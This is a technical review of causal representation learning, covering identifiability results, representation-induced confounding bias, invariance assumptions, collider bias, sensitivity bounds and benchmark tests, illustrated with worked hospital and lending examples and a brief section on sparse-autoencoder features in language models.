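This argument holds only if the causes produce the data in the same way everywhere. If the second hospital's machines sharpen their images automatically, the same infection will look different there, and the proof no longer applies. Hospitals could test for this by X-raying an identical test object on each machine. A bank faces the same problem if it introduces a new application form or lenders change how they report missed payments, but such changes are easy to find out about.

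**Paired views** are two observations of the same case in which some causes have stayed fixed. If the hospital scans a patient twice within an hour on different machines, the infection is the same in both images but the exposure may not be. Any number that changes between them can't be a pure measure of infection, which rules out w₁. Such pairs can separate the patient's properties from the scanner's, but not two properties of the patient that both stay fixed. This is probably the easiest of these assumptions for a hospital to meet, though the second scan adds some radiation. A bank could compare files on the same borrower from two credit agencies, but it would learn only about differences in record-keeping. It can't observe the same borrower twice with nothing changed except job security.

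### One intervention for each latent variable

Most of these arguments assumed that the causes are independent. When the causes affect one another, some of the clearest results come from interventions. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where each latent variable is a linear function of its direct causes plus noise, and the observed variables are a linear mixture of the latent ones.

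They distinguish soft interventions, which change how a variable depends on its causes, from perfect ones, which cut it off from its causes but may leave it random. They prove that one perfect intervention on each latent variable, together with ordinary data, is enough to recover the latent variables and their graph. In the worst case, every one of these interventions is necessary, because if even one latent variable lacks an intervention, nobody can tell some models apart.

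They show this with a small example. In the first model, Z₂ affects Z₁:

Z₂ = ε₂, Z₁ = −Z₂ + ε₁  
X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂, X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂

In the second, neither latent variable affects the other:

Z₂ = ε₂, Z₁ = ε₁  
X₁ = −2Z₁ + 4Z₂, X₂ = 2Z₁ − 3Z₂

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are independent noise with variance 1. Substituting the noise terms gives X₁ = −2ε₁ + 4ε₂ and X₂ = 2ε₁ − 3ε₂ in both models, so the models fit ordinary data equally well. They also fit equally well after an intervention that cuts the variance of Z₂ to a quarter. An auditor with only these data could report a causal link or its absence, and nobody could show that either report was wrong.

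An intervention on Z₁ would distinguish the two models. Replacing Z₁ with fresh noise of variance 1 would reduce the variance of X₁ from 20 to 8 in the first model but leave it at 20 in the second.

The general proof compares the inverse covariance matrices of the observed data with and without an intervention. If the intervened variable has no causes of its own, the difference between the matrices has rank one, meaning that the change is along a single direction. Otherwise the difference has rank two. An analyst can use this to find the variables with no causes first and then work down the graph. The rank also provides a partial test of whether each intervention affects only one latent variable, because intervening on several at once usually raises it.

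Squires and colleagues suggest cells exposed to small molecules as an application, but expect only some molecules to be selective enough. The hospital is in a much worse position because it can't assign infections at random. It can run a randomized trial of a drug that kills bacteria, but the bacterial count would still depend on how severe the infection was, so the intervention on the count would be soft. With soft interventions alone, the theorem recovers which variables come before which, but not which effects are direct.

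A bank can randomize interest rates and credit limits, but not its customers' job security. A factory closure changes job security from outside, but it also changes local house prices, so it fails the requirement to affect one variable at a time.

### Newer results

Later work relaxed the linear assumption first. In *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023), Buchholz and colleagues allow the observed data to be a nonlinear function of the latent variables, which is closer to how an X-ray arises. They still need one perfect intervention per latent variable, and their proof excludes interventions that set a variable to one fixed value. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) covers linear models with more latent variables than observed ones. One perfect intervention on each latent variable is still enough, but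 only if the data are non-Gaussian, because covariances alone no longer suffice.

Ng and Xie's assumptions come closest to the conditions in hospitals and banks. Their 2025 theorem, as revised in 2026, allows soft changes that affect several latent variables at once, without anyone having to know which ones, but it requires many environments. Under their conditions, two latent variables, one causing the other, require eight environments, and ten in a simple chain require 48. The environments must also differ in enough independent ways. A national bank with hundreds of branches might have enough of them, but a hospital group probably wouldn't.

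The theorem recovers the whole graph, but it recovers each latent variable only up to a mixture with some of its direct causes. A variable may be mixed with any direct cause that also directly affects everything the variable directly affects. In the hospital's graph, severity is such a cause of treatment, because both directly affect death. If treatment intensity were a latent variable, its learned version could therefore mix treatment with severity, which confounds treatment's effect on death, even though the learned graph would be correct. An auditor who raised this learned variable to see the effect of more treatment could also be raising severity.

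Zhang and colleagues need no interventions or data from multiple environments. They assume that each latent variable takes a few separate values, such as a disease that is present or absent, and that each observed variable depends on only some of the latent variables. A single data set then identifies the latent variables up to relabelling, except for a negligible set of parameter values. The latent variables' values also keep their meaning, because a yes-or-no variable can't be rescaled. This result suits a table of symptoms better than most in the field, but their tests used educational assessments and synthetic images.

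Their model also assumes that symptoms are unrelated among patients with the same combination of diseases. Two results from the same badly stored blood sample would violate this assumption, and the hospital could look for such correlations among these patients. The algorithm may also leave some edges undirected, since it recovers only a class of graphs that imply the same conditional independences.

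Auditors also want to know what a model will do somewhere new. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, point out that two models can agree in every observed condition and differ in an unobserved one. They track how the distribution of latent concepts c changes between a reference condition a₀ and another condition a:

log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀)

Two models that agree in the observed conditions also agree in a new one if and only if the relations between these quantities also hold there. Suppose a hospital has seen patients on drug A, on drug B and on neither. The existing data determine the distribution for patients on both drugs if we assume that the drugs' effects on this quantity add together, but not if the drugs interact in some unknown way. A bank that has seen high interest rates and high unemployment only at different times has the same problem.

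These theorems apply when data are unlimited and their assumptions hold exactly. Moran and Aragam list sample size, uncertainty and slightly wrong assumptions among the underexplored questions. So even a hospital that met a theorem's assumptions would often not know how many X-rays it needed.

### Features inside language models

The same question arises for sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into features. If a feature is active on text about deception, researchers may call it the deception feature. Joshi and colleagues distinguish between a feature being readable, meaning that a short description predicts when it is active, and being unique. A readable feature may not be unique, because another equally good set of features might divide the same activity differently.

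Training an autoencoder yields one sparse set of features that reconstructs the activity well. Penalising non-zero numbers rules out some rotations. Describing the severely infected patient in the earlier example takes one non-zero number on the true axes and two on the rotated ones, so the penalty favours the true axes. But this proves that the features are unique only if the real concepts are sparse in the right way. Autoencoders also typically have many more features than the activity has dimensions, a setting that Moran and Aragam say most causal representation learning does not cover.

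An accurate description of a learned variable doesn't establish that the variable matches a real concept. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Heap and others in which automatic descriptions scored highly even for random structure. The accuracy that Tigges and colleagues found for descriptions of neurons is evidence of the same general kind. It supports claims about when a neuron is active, but doesn't settle whether the description names a real concept or only part of several. Neurons do have the advantage that everyone who examines the same trained network finds the same ones.

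Varied data can help fix the meaning of a learned variable. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. The method provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. But if sentiment never changes in the pairs without a change of topic, the method can't separate the two. Researchers can avoid this problem more easily than the hospital can, because they can write a positive and a negative review of the same restaurant.

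Some uses don't need a unique answer. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have used directions inside models to make the models refuse requests, and have taught chess grandmasters concepts extracted from a chess program. Someone who only wants to change a behaviour can measure whether it changed. But a safety auditor may need to claim that a model has no representation of deception other than the one already found, which is much harder to support.

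### Which "what if" questions a model can answer

A model may be unable to answer an auditor's counterfactual questions even when everyone agrees on what its variables mean. In *From Black-box to Causal-box*, Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025) work out when it can. They call a type of model causally interpretable for a question if any two models of that type that fit the observed data identically also give the same answer.

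Hwang and colleagues give the example of a model that rates the attractiveness of faces. It gives a high rating if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones, and smiling affects how high the cheekbones look. If a man with high cheekbones is smiling in a photograph, the rating he would have received without smiling depends on whether his cheekbones would still have looked high. Hwang and colleagues describe two accounts of how smiling affects cheekbones that fit the data equally well. The chance of a high rating without the smile is 30% under one account and 50% under the other.

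Let T be the features that the model uses and W the features that the question changes. The question has a single answer if and only if

T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W)

where ND(W) contains the features that W does not affect, directly or indirectly. The model may use smiling and gender, but not cheekbones. An ordinary image network never passes, because it uses the pixels and every feature affects those. Concept bottleneck models, which predict from named concepts, pass for some questions and fail for others.

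In the earlier example, the bank's auditor edited the income on an application and reran the model. By the same criterion, if the model uses only income and age, the new prediction is the one it would have made had the applicant really earned more. If the model also uses savings, which income affects, the two predictions can differ.

Dropping savings would make the answer reliable but probably make the model worse at predicting defaults. Hwang and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general, and that the more counterfactual questions a model has to answer, the fewer features it may use. They also show that each set of questions has a single largest set of permitted features. They ran a test on images of coloured digits in which the digit affected a bar at the top. The model that used all the features was the most accurate, but estimates of what it would predict for a different digit had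 a high error.

This is a result about given variables, since it assumes that someone has already named the features and can extract them from the image. It requires less causal knowledge than a full diagram does, because the bank needs to list only what income affects. But if the bank wrongly leaves savings off that list, the auditor will still get a single answer about the applicant, which may be wrong.

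## How a wrong causal assumption becomes a biased prediction

Suppose the imaginary hospital has a second treatment, which lowers every patient's risk of death by 5 percentage points. Half of the patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Without the treatment, 40% of the severely ill patients and 10% of the mildly ill patients would die. Doctors give the treatment to 80% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the mildly ill patients.

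A network compresses each patient's record into a few numbers, and those numbers carry no trace of severity. An analyst who has only these numbers must compare everyone who got the treatment with everyone who didn't:

Treated: 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 5% = 29% die  
Untreated: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16% die

The treatment now seems to raise the risk of death by 13 points. The whole error of 18 points comes from severity. A severe patient's risk is 30 points higher than a mild one's, and severe patients make up 80% of the treated but only 20% of the untreated:

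apparent effect = −5 + 30 × (0.8 − 0.2) = +13 points

The size of the error depends on the share of patients who are severe. If doctors prescribe by the same rule in a younger group where only 20% are severe, severe patients make up half of the treated and about 6% of the untreated. As a result, 20% of the treated and about 12% of the untreated die, so the treatment seems to raise the risk of death by about 8 percentage points in this group. The analyst would report that the treatment harms one group more than the other, even though it helps both equally.

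### Wrong effects and wrong risks

A model that predicts 29% for treated patients and 16% for untreated ones matches the hospital's records exactly. As with the first drug, the harm begins when someone mistakes the difference for the treatment's effect.

Without severity, a model also predicts individual risk less accurately. Under the doctors' current treatment habits, 36% of severe patients and 9% of mild ones die, or 22.5% overall. A model without information on severity or treatment predicts 22.5% for everyone, which is 13.5 points too low for severe patients and 13.5 too high for mild ones. In the younger group, where 14.4% die, the prediction is about 8 points too high on average.

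Keeping severity in the model fixes those errors, but people can still misread an ordinary predictor as causal. The model would predict a 36% risk of death for a severe patient because most severe patients in the records were treated. Without treatment, 40% would die. For mild patients, the model would predict 9%, while 10% would die without treatment. A hospital that used these predictions to decide who needs treatment would therefore underestimate the risk of going untreated, most of all for the patients whom doctors had treated most often. Kern, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Algorithms for reliable decision-making need causal reasoning* that training on records of past decisions can lead to systematic underestimates of this kind.

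Kern and colleagues argue that automated decisions need both identification and estimation. Effects, like representations, have to be identifiable before they are worth estimating from a limited sample. With 50 patients, a 95% confidence interval for the second treatment's apparent effect would run from about −10 to +36 points, which includes the true value of −5. With 5,000 patients, it would run from about +11 to +15, so more data would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

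They accept that prediction alone is sometimes enough, as in hospital discharge, where the decision typically doesn't change the course of the disease. Even then, they want developers to state that assumption so that someone may notice if it stops being true.

### How a representation loses a confounder

The hospital had recorded severity, so the effect was identified until the network compressed the records. Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation*, call the resulting error **representation-induced confounding bias**. Write x for a patient's full record and φ for the numbers into which the network compresses it. They call a representation valid if it meets two conditions:

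τ(x) = τ(φ)  
τ(φ) = μ₁(φ) − μ₀(φ)

Here τ(x) is the treatment's average effect among patients with record x, and τ(φ) is its average effect among all patients who share the representation φ. Among the patients who share φ, μ₁(φ) is the average outcome of those who were treated and μ₀(φ) is the average outcome of those who were not.

The first condition fails if the network groups together patients who respond differently. An analyst can still get a correct average for the combined group, which Melnychuk and colleagues consider good enough for many medical and policy decisions. The second condition fails if comparing treated and untreated patients no longer gives the true effect, even with unlimited data. In the severity example, the first condition holds because the effect is −5 for everyone, but the second fails because the comparison gives +13.

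A network can safely discard noise and variables that influence only who gets the treatment, such as which doctor was on duty, but not severity. One reason it might discard severity is that its representation has too few dimensions.

Another reason is balancing, which makes the treated and untreated groups look alike. In this hospital severity is what distinguishes the two groups, so balancing removes information about it. Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Orthogonal Representation Learning for Estimating Causal Quantities* that if the balancing penalty is strong enough, the best representation gives every patient the same number, which leaves the analyst with the raw difference between treated and untreated patients, the misleading +13. They conclude that balancing generally harms effect estimates but helps in special cases, where the patients whom doctors nearly always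 treat alike also differ little in how they respond. The amount of detail lost depends on the method. *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine* (2026) found that, on simulated tumours, its own form of balancing preserved more of the patients' details than established forms did.

Many representations of health records come from autoencoders, which compress a record and then try to rebuild it. *When Reconstruction Is Not Enough* (Cao, 2026) explains why these networks tend to drop rare diagnoses. If 2% of patients have a condition, a network that always rebuilds the record without it will be right 98% of the time. But doctors may choose the treatment because of that condition. Cao proves, for a linear model, that discarding a variable can cause an arbitrarily large bias while barely reducing reconstruction accuracy.

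Changing the training goal doesn't solve this if the goal depends only on the patients' characteristics. If two hospitals had identical patients, but doctors prescribed by severity in one and by coin toss in the other, any such training would produce the same representation in both. If that representation lost the information about severity, the estimated average effect would be right where doctors tossed a coin and have the wrong sign where they prescribed by severity. Cao proves more generally that meeting a training goal of this type can't guarantee that a representation has kept the information the analyst needs.

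Explaining how a treatment works requires even more information than estimating whether it works. In one of Cao's simulations, the network discarded a diagnosis that 10% of patients had and that affected the treatment, a mediator and the outcome. The estimated average treatment effect was off by only 0.004, but the estimated effect through the mediator was off by 0.186, and the remaining effect was off by nearly as much in the opposite direction. The 95% confidence intervals for the mediated effect contained the true value in 37.5% of runs with 1,000 patients and 1.5% of runs with 3,000. An auditor could therefore confirm the overall effect against a randomized trial and still accept a false account of how the treatment works. The small error in the overall effect was partly luck, since under Cao's formula a lost variable's influences on the outcome can cancel out, though they didn't in the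 severity example.

### When the assumed causal direction is wrong

Methods that learn invariant features can go wrong even if the network keeps every confounder, because what should stay the same across environments depends on what causes what. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, showed this for data in which either the features cause the outcome or the outcome causes the features. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, extended it to three structures, and *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* builds on those. With φ(X) for the representation, Y for the outcome, E for the environment and ⊥ for "is independent of", they are:

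| Structure | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal: the outcome causes the features | Eye disease alters a photograph of the retina | φ(X) ⊥ E, given Y |
| Confounded-descendant: the features include causes of the outcome, along with others that merely go with it | Predicting a disease from many medical tests | Y ⊥ E, given φ(X) |
| Confounded-outcome: features cause the outcome, and a hidden factor affects both the outcome and irrelevant features | Readers judge whether a product review is helpful | φ(X) ⊥ E |

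These requirements generally conflict. Suppose that at two clinics, a disease makes 80% of ill patients cough, and 10% of healthy patients cough anyway. Half of the patients at clinic A are ill, compared with a tenth at clinic B. The disease causes the cough, so the structure is anti-causal. A model that uses the cough meets the anti-causal requirement because the share of ill patients who cough is the same at both clinics, as is the share of healthy patients who cough.

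Suppose a developer imposes the confounded-outcome requirement that the representation have the same distribution at both clinics. At clinic A, 45% of patients cough, compared with 17% at clinic B. The representation can meet the requirement only if it leaves out the cough, which is the only useful information the model has.

The confounded-descendant requirement fails differently. Patients with the same representation must be equally likely to be ill at both clinics, but a coughing patient has an 89% chance of being ill at A and a 47% chance at B. Ignoring the cough doesn't help, because the overall rates are 50% and 10%. But if each clinic's scanner leaves a recognisable mark on its images, the model can meet the requirement by including that mark in the representation. The representation then reveals the clinic, so knowing the clinic adds nothing more. A rule meant to remove scanner artefacts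 would have made the model rely on them. This is one way that imposing the wrong invariance could increase dependence on spurious factors, as Wang and Veitch warn it may.

The opposite mistake is just as harmful. Suppose 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers develop a disease at both clinic A and clinic B, but half of A's patients smoke and only a fifth of B's do. Among patients with the disease, 75% are smokers at A and 43% at B. A developer who assumed that the disease caused the smoking would require these shares to match, which would force the model to discard smoking, a real cause of the disease.

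Veitch and colleagues found a similar effect in real text. They trained language models to recognise from Amazon reviews whether a product was clothing, which shouldn't depend on whether the reviewer liked it. They then tested the models on reviews with positive adjectives swapped for negative ones and vice versa. The penalty that matched the anti-causal structure made the predictions more stable under these swaps, while the mismatched one made them less stable than no penalty.

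The causal structure of medical data can be hard to identify, because one record may contain symptoms that the disease causes, habits that cause the disease, and measurements that share a cause with it. Wang and Veitch's clearest medical case is a network that screened photographs for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. Its performance varied with the room lighting, the condition of the cameras and the use of eye drops. The disease affects the photograph, so the anti-causal requirement applies. The other two requirements would not have reduced the network's sensitivity to lighting.

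### Selecting patients by a common effect

Putting numbers on the earlier intensive-care example shows how large an error a collider can cause. Suppose 20% of the people who come to an emergency department have a severe infection, 20% have a weak heart, and the two are unrelated. Intensive care admits everyone who has either. Among its patients:

P(weak heart | infection) = 20%  
P(weak heart | no infection) = 100%

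The first line is the ordinary rate, because the infection alone was enough for admission. The second line follows because a patient without an infection must have been admitted for some other reason.

To see what this does to predictions, suppose the risk of death is 5%, plus 10 points for a severe infection and 30 for a weak heart. An analyst who has only intensive-care records, with no measurement of heart function, will find:

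apparent effect of infection = 10 + 30 × (0.2 − 1) = −14 points

A dangerous infection seems to protect people in intensive care, where the model correctly predicts a risk of 21% with an infection and 35% without. In the emergency department, patients without an infection have a risk of only 11%, but the model would still predict 35%. The model therefore gets the infection's effect wrong everywhere, and gets the risks wrong wherever patients aren't selected as they are for intensive care. Lenders face a related problem because they see repayments only from the applicants they accepted. In models of investment returns, controlling for the wrong variable can reverse the sign of an estimated effect.

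Measuring heart function would solve the problem here, because the infection adds its true 10 points among patients with weak hearts. But even with complete data, an analyst can introduce the same error by adding "admitted to intensive care" to a causal model built on given variables, as if it were a confounder. A network can also introduce this error without anyone choosing to. If the network compresses a patient's whole stay, the representation may include traces of intensive care, such as ventilator settings. Cao therefore recommends computing the representation only from data recorded before the treatment. That removes colliders that arise after treatment, though a variable recorded earlier can occasionally be a collider too.

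### Bounding the error

Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel's reply to a lost confounder is to calculate how wrong the estimate could be. They measure how much the representation distorts the odds of treatment by finding a number Γ (gamma) that satisfies

1/Γ ≤ (odds of treatment given the full record) / (odds given the representation) ≤ Γ

for all patients who share a representation. If Γ is 1, the representation has kept everything about who gets the treatment. In the severity example, the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 for severe patients, 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for mild ones and 1 for an analyst who can't distinguish them, so Γ is 4.

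Because doctors treat severe patients more often than mild ones, a correct analysis would count each treated severe patient as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 patients and each treated mild patient as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The analyst doesn't know which patients are severe, but can calculate the extremes. If every treated patient who died should count as 0.625, the death rate under treatment would be 18%. If as many of them as possible should count as 2.5, it would be 56%. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 10% to 40%. The treatment's effect on the death rate must therefore lie between 18 − 40 = −22 and 56 − 10 = +46 percentage points.

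This range contains the true effect of −5, but also zero. Melnychuk and colleagues propose treating a patient if the whole range shows a benefit, not treating if the whole range shows harm, and otherwise deferring the decision. Here their rule would lead to deferral, which is much better than telling doctors to stop using a helpful treatment.

They tested the rule on data for which they knew the right decisions. On one simulated data set, an ordinary network with a one-number representation chose wrongly for 31% of patients. When the network could defer, the error rate fell by about 13 points. That figure covers only the decisions it still made, so part of the improvement may come from avoiding hard cases. The error rate rose in a few settings, mostly for a network with strong balancing, and in one case it rose by 19 points.

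The bounds assume that the hospital has recorded every confounder. If the hospital had not recorded severity, the full record would predict treatment no better than the representation did. Γ would be 1, and the range would shrink to a single wrong estimate of +13. The bounds can also be too wide, because Γ rises when the network loses harmless information about which doctor was on duty.

### Guessing the strength of a hidden confounder

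Sensitivity analysis deals with confounders that nobody recorded. The analyst assumes a limit on how strongly a hidden variable could influence treatment, works out which effects are possible under that limit, and repeats this with other limits. Analysts can use the same Γ as the limit, but here an expert has to choose its value.

For the second treatment, the estimate is +13 points at Γ = 1. At Γ = 1.5 the range is about +4 to +23, so the treatment still looks harmful, and at about Γ = 1.8 the range reaches zero. The analyst can report that the apparent harm might be an illusion if some hidden variable changes the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.8 or more. Doctors can then discuss whether such a variable is plausible. In this hospital, severity changes the odds by a factor of 4, so an expert who was sure that no variable could exceed 1.5 would reject a good treatment.

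Kern and colleagues recommend research on such methods, and say that unverifiable causal assumptions should be a "red flag" for automated decisions about health, safety or legal outcomes. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude almost every treatment model trained on ordinary records, because no amount of such data can prove that there is no hidden confounder. A more workable reading is that developers should have to show how strong a confounder would need to be to change the decision.

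### Keeping the original record

If the network lost the confounder, the analyst can go back to the record. Cao suggests checking whether the full record predicts treatment or outcome better than the representation does. It clearly would in the severity example, where the representation gives every patient a 50% chance of treatment when the true chances are 80% and 20%. In the simulation, the check flagged the discarded diagnosis in every run, and giving the analyst a short list of important confounders, including that diagnosis, restored accurate confidence intervals. However, passing the check doesn't prove that a representation is safe, and the list helps only if someone knows which confounders to include.

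Melnychuk and colleagues' 2025 method uses the full record to correct for who got treated, and uses the representation only to describe how effects vary between patients. On 77 standard test data sets, it improved one common network's estimates of individual effects in 67–69% of runs. Even if the representation still lost severity, the method would give the correct average of −5 for the patients the network grouped together. *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap* (2026) instead proposes representations that lose no confounding information. None of these methods can recover a confounder that the hospital didn't record.

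### Learning the structure from data

The remedy for a wrong causal direction is to use the data to choose among the three requirements. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* measures how badly a representation violates each one and, during training, gives more weight to the one it violates least. The idea is that a model can meet the right requirement and still predict well, but loses useful information if it meets a wrong one. In the example of the two clinics, a model can use the cough and still meet the anti-causal requirement, but it must drop the cough to meet the requirement that its representation have the same distribution at both clinics.

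On synthetic data with 5,000 cases, the method chose the right structure in at least 95% of runs. On data simulated from published causal networks, it did so in 75–95%. The method assumes that the true structure is one of the three, which excludes feedback such as doctors changing their prescribing in response to results. The environments must also differ enough, and there should be at least three. With two, accuracy in one test fell from 89% to 71.5%. The independence tests assume that noise adds to the signal instead of interacting with it. A scanner mark could presumably also mislead the method, because the mark lets a model meet a wrong requirement without giving up any useful information.

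Choosing the right causal structure doesn't guarantee good predictions. In one test, the model had to sort handwritten digits into low and high. The digits' colour matched the answer in 80–90% of training images but only 10% of test images. The method identified the anti-causal structure in 92% of runs and reached 45.2% accuracy, compared with 27.2% for ordinary training and about 50% for random guessing. A competing method that enforced the correct requirement from the start had the lowest accuracy, 10.3%. The researchers also set the strength of the penalty by checking accuracy in the test environment, which a hospital can't do for patients it hasn't yet seen.

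Users of the method can at least tell when none of the three structures fits. On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, none of the structures' requirements held exactly, whichever style the researchers left out of training. They therefore describe the structure chosen in each case as the closest of the three and don't claim that it is the true one.

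## Tests on data whose true causes are known

A hospital can't easily check whether a number learned by a model tracks how far a patient's infection has spread, because it would need a separate measure of that spread. Researchers therefore test causal representation learning on laboratory equipment and simulations in which they set the causes themselves.

### A light tunnel with five inputs

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a closed chamber with a coloured light source, two rotating polarizing filters and a camera. A computer sets five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights, and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the filters. The filters scale the light that reaches the camera by a factor proportional to

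cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀

where β₀ is the light that leaks through even when the filters are at right angles. Sensors also record the brightness at several points, the current drawn by the light source, and the filter angles.

A learner receives the images or sensor readings and has to recover the inputs. This should be easy by the field's standards. A small network can produce realistic imitations of the images, and an ordinary network trained with the true inputs as labels can recover all five from new images, so the images contain the necessary information.

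The computer draws the inputs from a causal model the researchers wrote, in which some inputs affect others. The test therefore shows how well the methods work on real images, but can't show whether causes in the world fit the methods' assumptions about causal structure. To find out how much harder real images make the task, Gamella and colleagues also ran each method on data from a noise-free simulator with the same inputs.

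Two of their scores need explaining. The **mean correlation coefficient** pairs each true cause with a different learned number, choosing the pairs that give the highest total correlation, and averages the results:

MCC = (1/d) × Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ₍π(i)₎)|

Here d is the number of causes, zᵢ is a true cause and ẑ₍π(i)₎ is the learned number paired with it. A perfect score is 1. The **structural Hamming distance** counts the arrows that must be added, removed or reversed to turn the learned causal graph into the true one, so a perfect score is 0.

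They tested one method from each of three families. The contrastive method (Buchholz et al., 2023) compares ordinary data with data from an intervention on each input. CITRIS uses data from the system over time, and the researchers label which input they changed at each step. CITRIS is scored by R², the share of a cause's variation that a learned number can predict.

| Method and score | Perfect score | Real data | Simulated data |
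|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: mean correlation | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive: errors in the graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: R² for the correct pairs | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: highest R² for a wrong pair | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method did fairly well on simulated images but failed on real ones. Five inputs form only ten pairs, so a graph with 7.6 errors is very poor. Five runs from different random starting points also produced very different graphs. CITRIS failed on both kinds of data.

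The third family, multiview learning, looks for causes that two sets of measurements share. For example, the camera images depend on all five inputs, while the electrical current and the first light sensors depend only on the three colours. Comparing the two sets should therefore recover the colours, and it consistently did. Comparing the images with each filter's angle sensor, which measures the angle almost perfectly, should also have recovered that angle. It didn't, because the network that processed the images failed to pick up the angles, although a network with the same design could do so when trained with labels. The method did about as well on simulated data as on real data.

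Gamella and colleagues write that a method can fail because the data break its assumptions or because training does not find the solution that the theory predicts. They attribute the contrastive method's failure to its assumption that each image is a fixed function of the causes, since the tunnel's lights flicker 2,000 times a second and its sensors add noise. The method has to detect interventions from small statistical differences, which noise could easily hide. X-ray images are also noisy, so a hospital using the method should expect the same problem.

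The other two failures are harder to explain, and probably happened for both reasons. Simple programming errors are unlikely, since the researchers ran preliminary tests on the kinds of synthetic data used in the original papers, tried many settings, and consulted the developers of two of the methods. The inputs and the relationships between them were known, so in all three cases the fault lay in a learned causal representation.

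They stress that only failure on this test is informative, because a method that can't handle such a simple system will probably fail on harder ones, but one that succeeds might still fail on X-rays. The inference from failure seems strongest for the contrastive method, whose problem with noise is likely to arise elsewhere. The multiview failure may be more specific to the tunnel, where the individual filter positions are visible only in a halo of reflected light around the edge of the image.

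### Information that is present but mixed

A representation can contain nearly all the information about the causes without having a separate number for each. In *CausalVerse*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) found this in computer-generated scenes. Their collection has 24, including robots and traffic, each with 3 to more than 100 causal variables. One test used still images of a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light bending as it passes between materials. They didn't adjust these scenes to satisfy the methods' assumptions, which is a fair imitation of how a hospital or bank would use the methods.

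| Method | Mean correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Training with the true causes as labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

R² here measures how well a regression can predict the true causes from all the learned numbers together. It can be high even when the correlation score is low. In the earlier example, the rotated numbers w₁ and w₂ each have a correlation of only 0.71 with either cause, but adding and subtracting them recovers both causes exactly, so R² is 1. If four independent causes were mixed evenly into four numbers, R² could still be 1 while the correlation score fell to 0.5.

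Contrastive learning had an R² of 0.97, so it had lost very little information about the ball, the spring or the light. But an auditor who labeled one of its numbers "the ball's mass" would probably be looking at a mixture of several properties. Chen and colleagues point out that contrastive and multiview learning are guaranteed to separate only blocks of causes, so their low correlation scores don't contradict the theory. It would still be a mistake to label the individual numbers.

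The auditor could train another model to extract each cause from the mixture, but this would require examples with known causes. With such examples, the auditor could do the same with an ordinary neural network, so a representation like this has little advantage over an ordinary one for reading variables one at a time.

Sufficient Change came closest to recovering separate variables, even though it had too few environments. It needs at least 2nₛ + 1 environments when nₛ latent dimensions vary between them, and the scenes had four. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of the spring scene with enough environments, the method's correlation score clearly improved. In another test, they gave it images with the wrong environment labels, and R² fell to −6.77. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always guessing each cause's average. A hospital group would make a similar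 mistake if it recorded the wrong site for its X-rays.

Recovering the causes from video was harder. On videos of falling objects and of a robot, none of five methods designed for sequences scored above 0.26 on correlation. Their R² values were between 0.49 and 0.65, so they also lost a good deal of information.

### How a score can report success falsely

The standard scores can be high for representations that haven't recovered the causes. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues showed this in *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) by constructing representations from formulas instead of training them, so they knew exactly what each one contained and could attribute any misleading result to the score.

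Correlated causes are the most worrying problem, because causal representation learning is meant for causes that affect one another. Suppose a network learns two mixtures of severity (z₁) and scanner exposure (z₂), each with variance 1:

v₁ = 3z₁ + 2z₂  
v₂ = 2z₁ + 3z₂

If the correlation between severity and exposure is ρ, the mean correlation coefficient is

MCC = (3 + 2ρ) / √(13 + 12ρ)

The score is 0.83 when severity and exposure are unrelated and 0.98 when their correlation is 0.9, even though the network mixes them in the same way both times. If sicker patients nearly always got a particular exposure, a hospital could therefore get an almost perfect score for numbers that still mix severity with exposure.

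The score can also fail to reflect missing causes. In one test, a representation that kept only one of ten causes scored 1.0, because the calculation included only causes that could be paired with a learned number. The score was correct for that one pair, but an auditor who took it as a measure of the whole representation would be badly misled.

Even random noise can score well, because with enough learned numbers some will match a cause by chance. For m learned numbers and n test cases, the score expected from noise grows roughly as √(2 ln m / n). In one setting with half as many learned numbers as test cases, noise scored 0.83. *Who Guards the Guardians?* considers the score unreliable once m is about a tenth of n. A representation with 64 numbers and 500 labelled test cases would exceed that limit. Comparing the result with the score of a random representation of the same size is an easy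 precaution.

R² stayed near zero for noise, but it can't show whether a network has separated the causes, because the regression undoes linear mixing. A low correlation score can also mislead. If a network stores an angle as its sine and cosine, neither value correlates perfectly with the angle, so the score falls to about 0.85 even though the two values together determine the angle.

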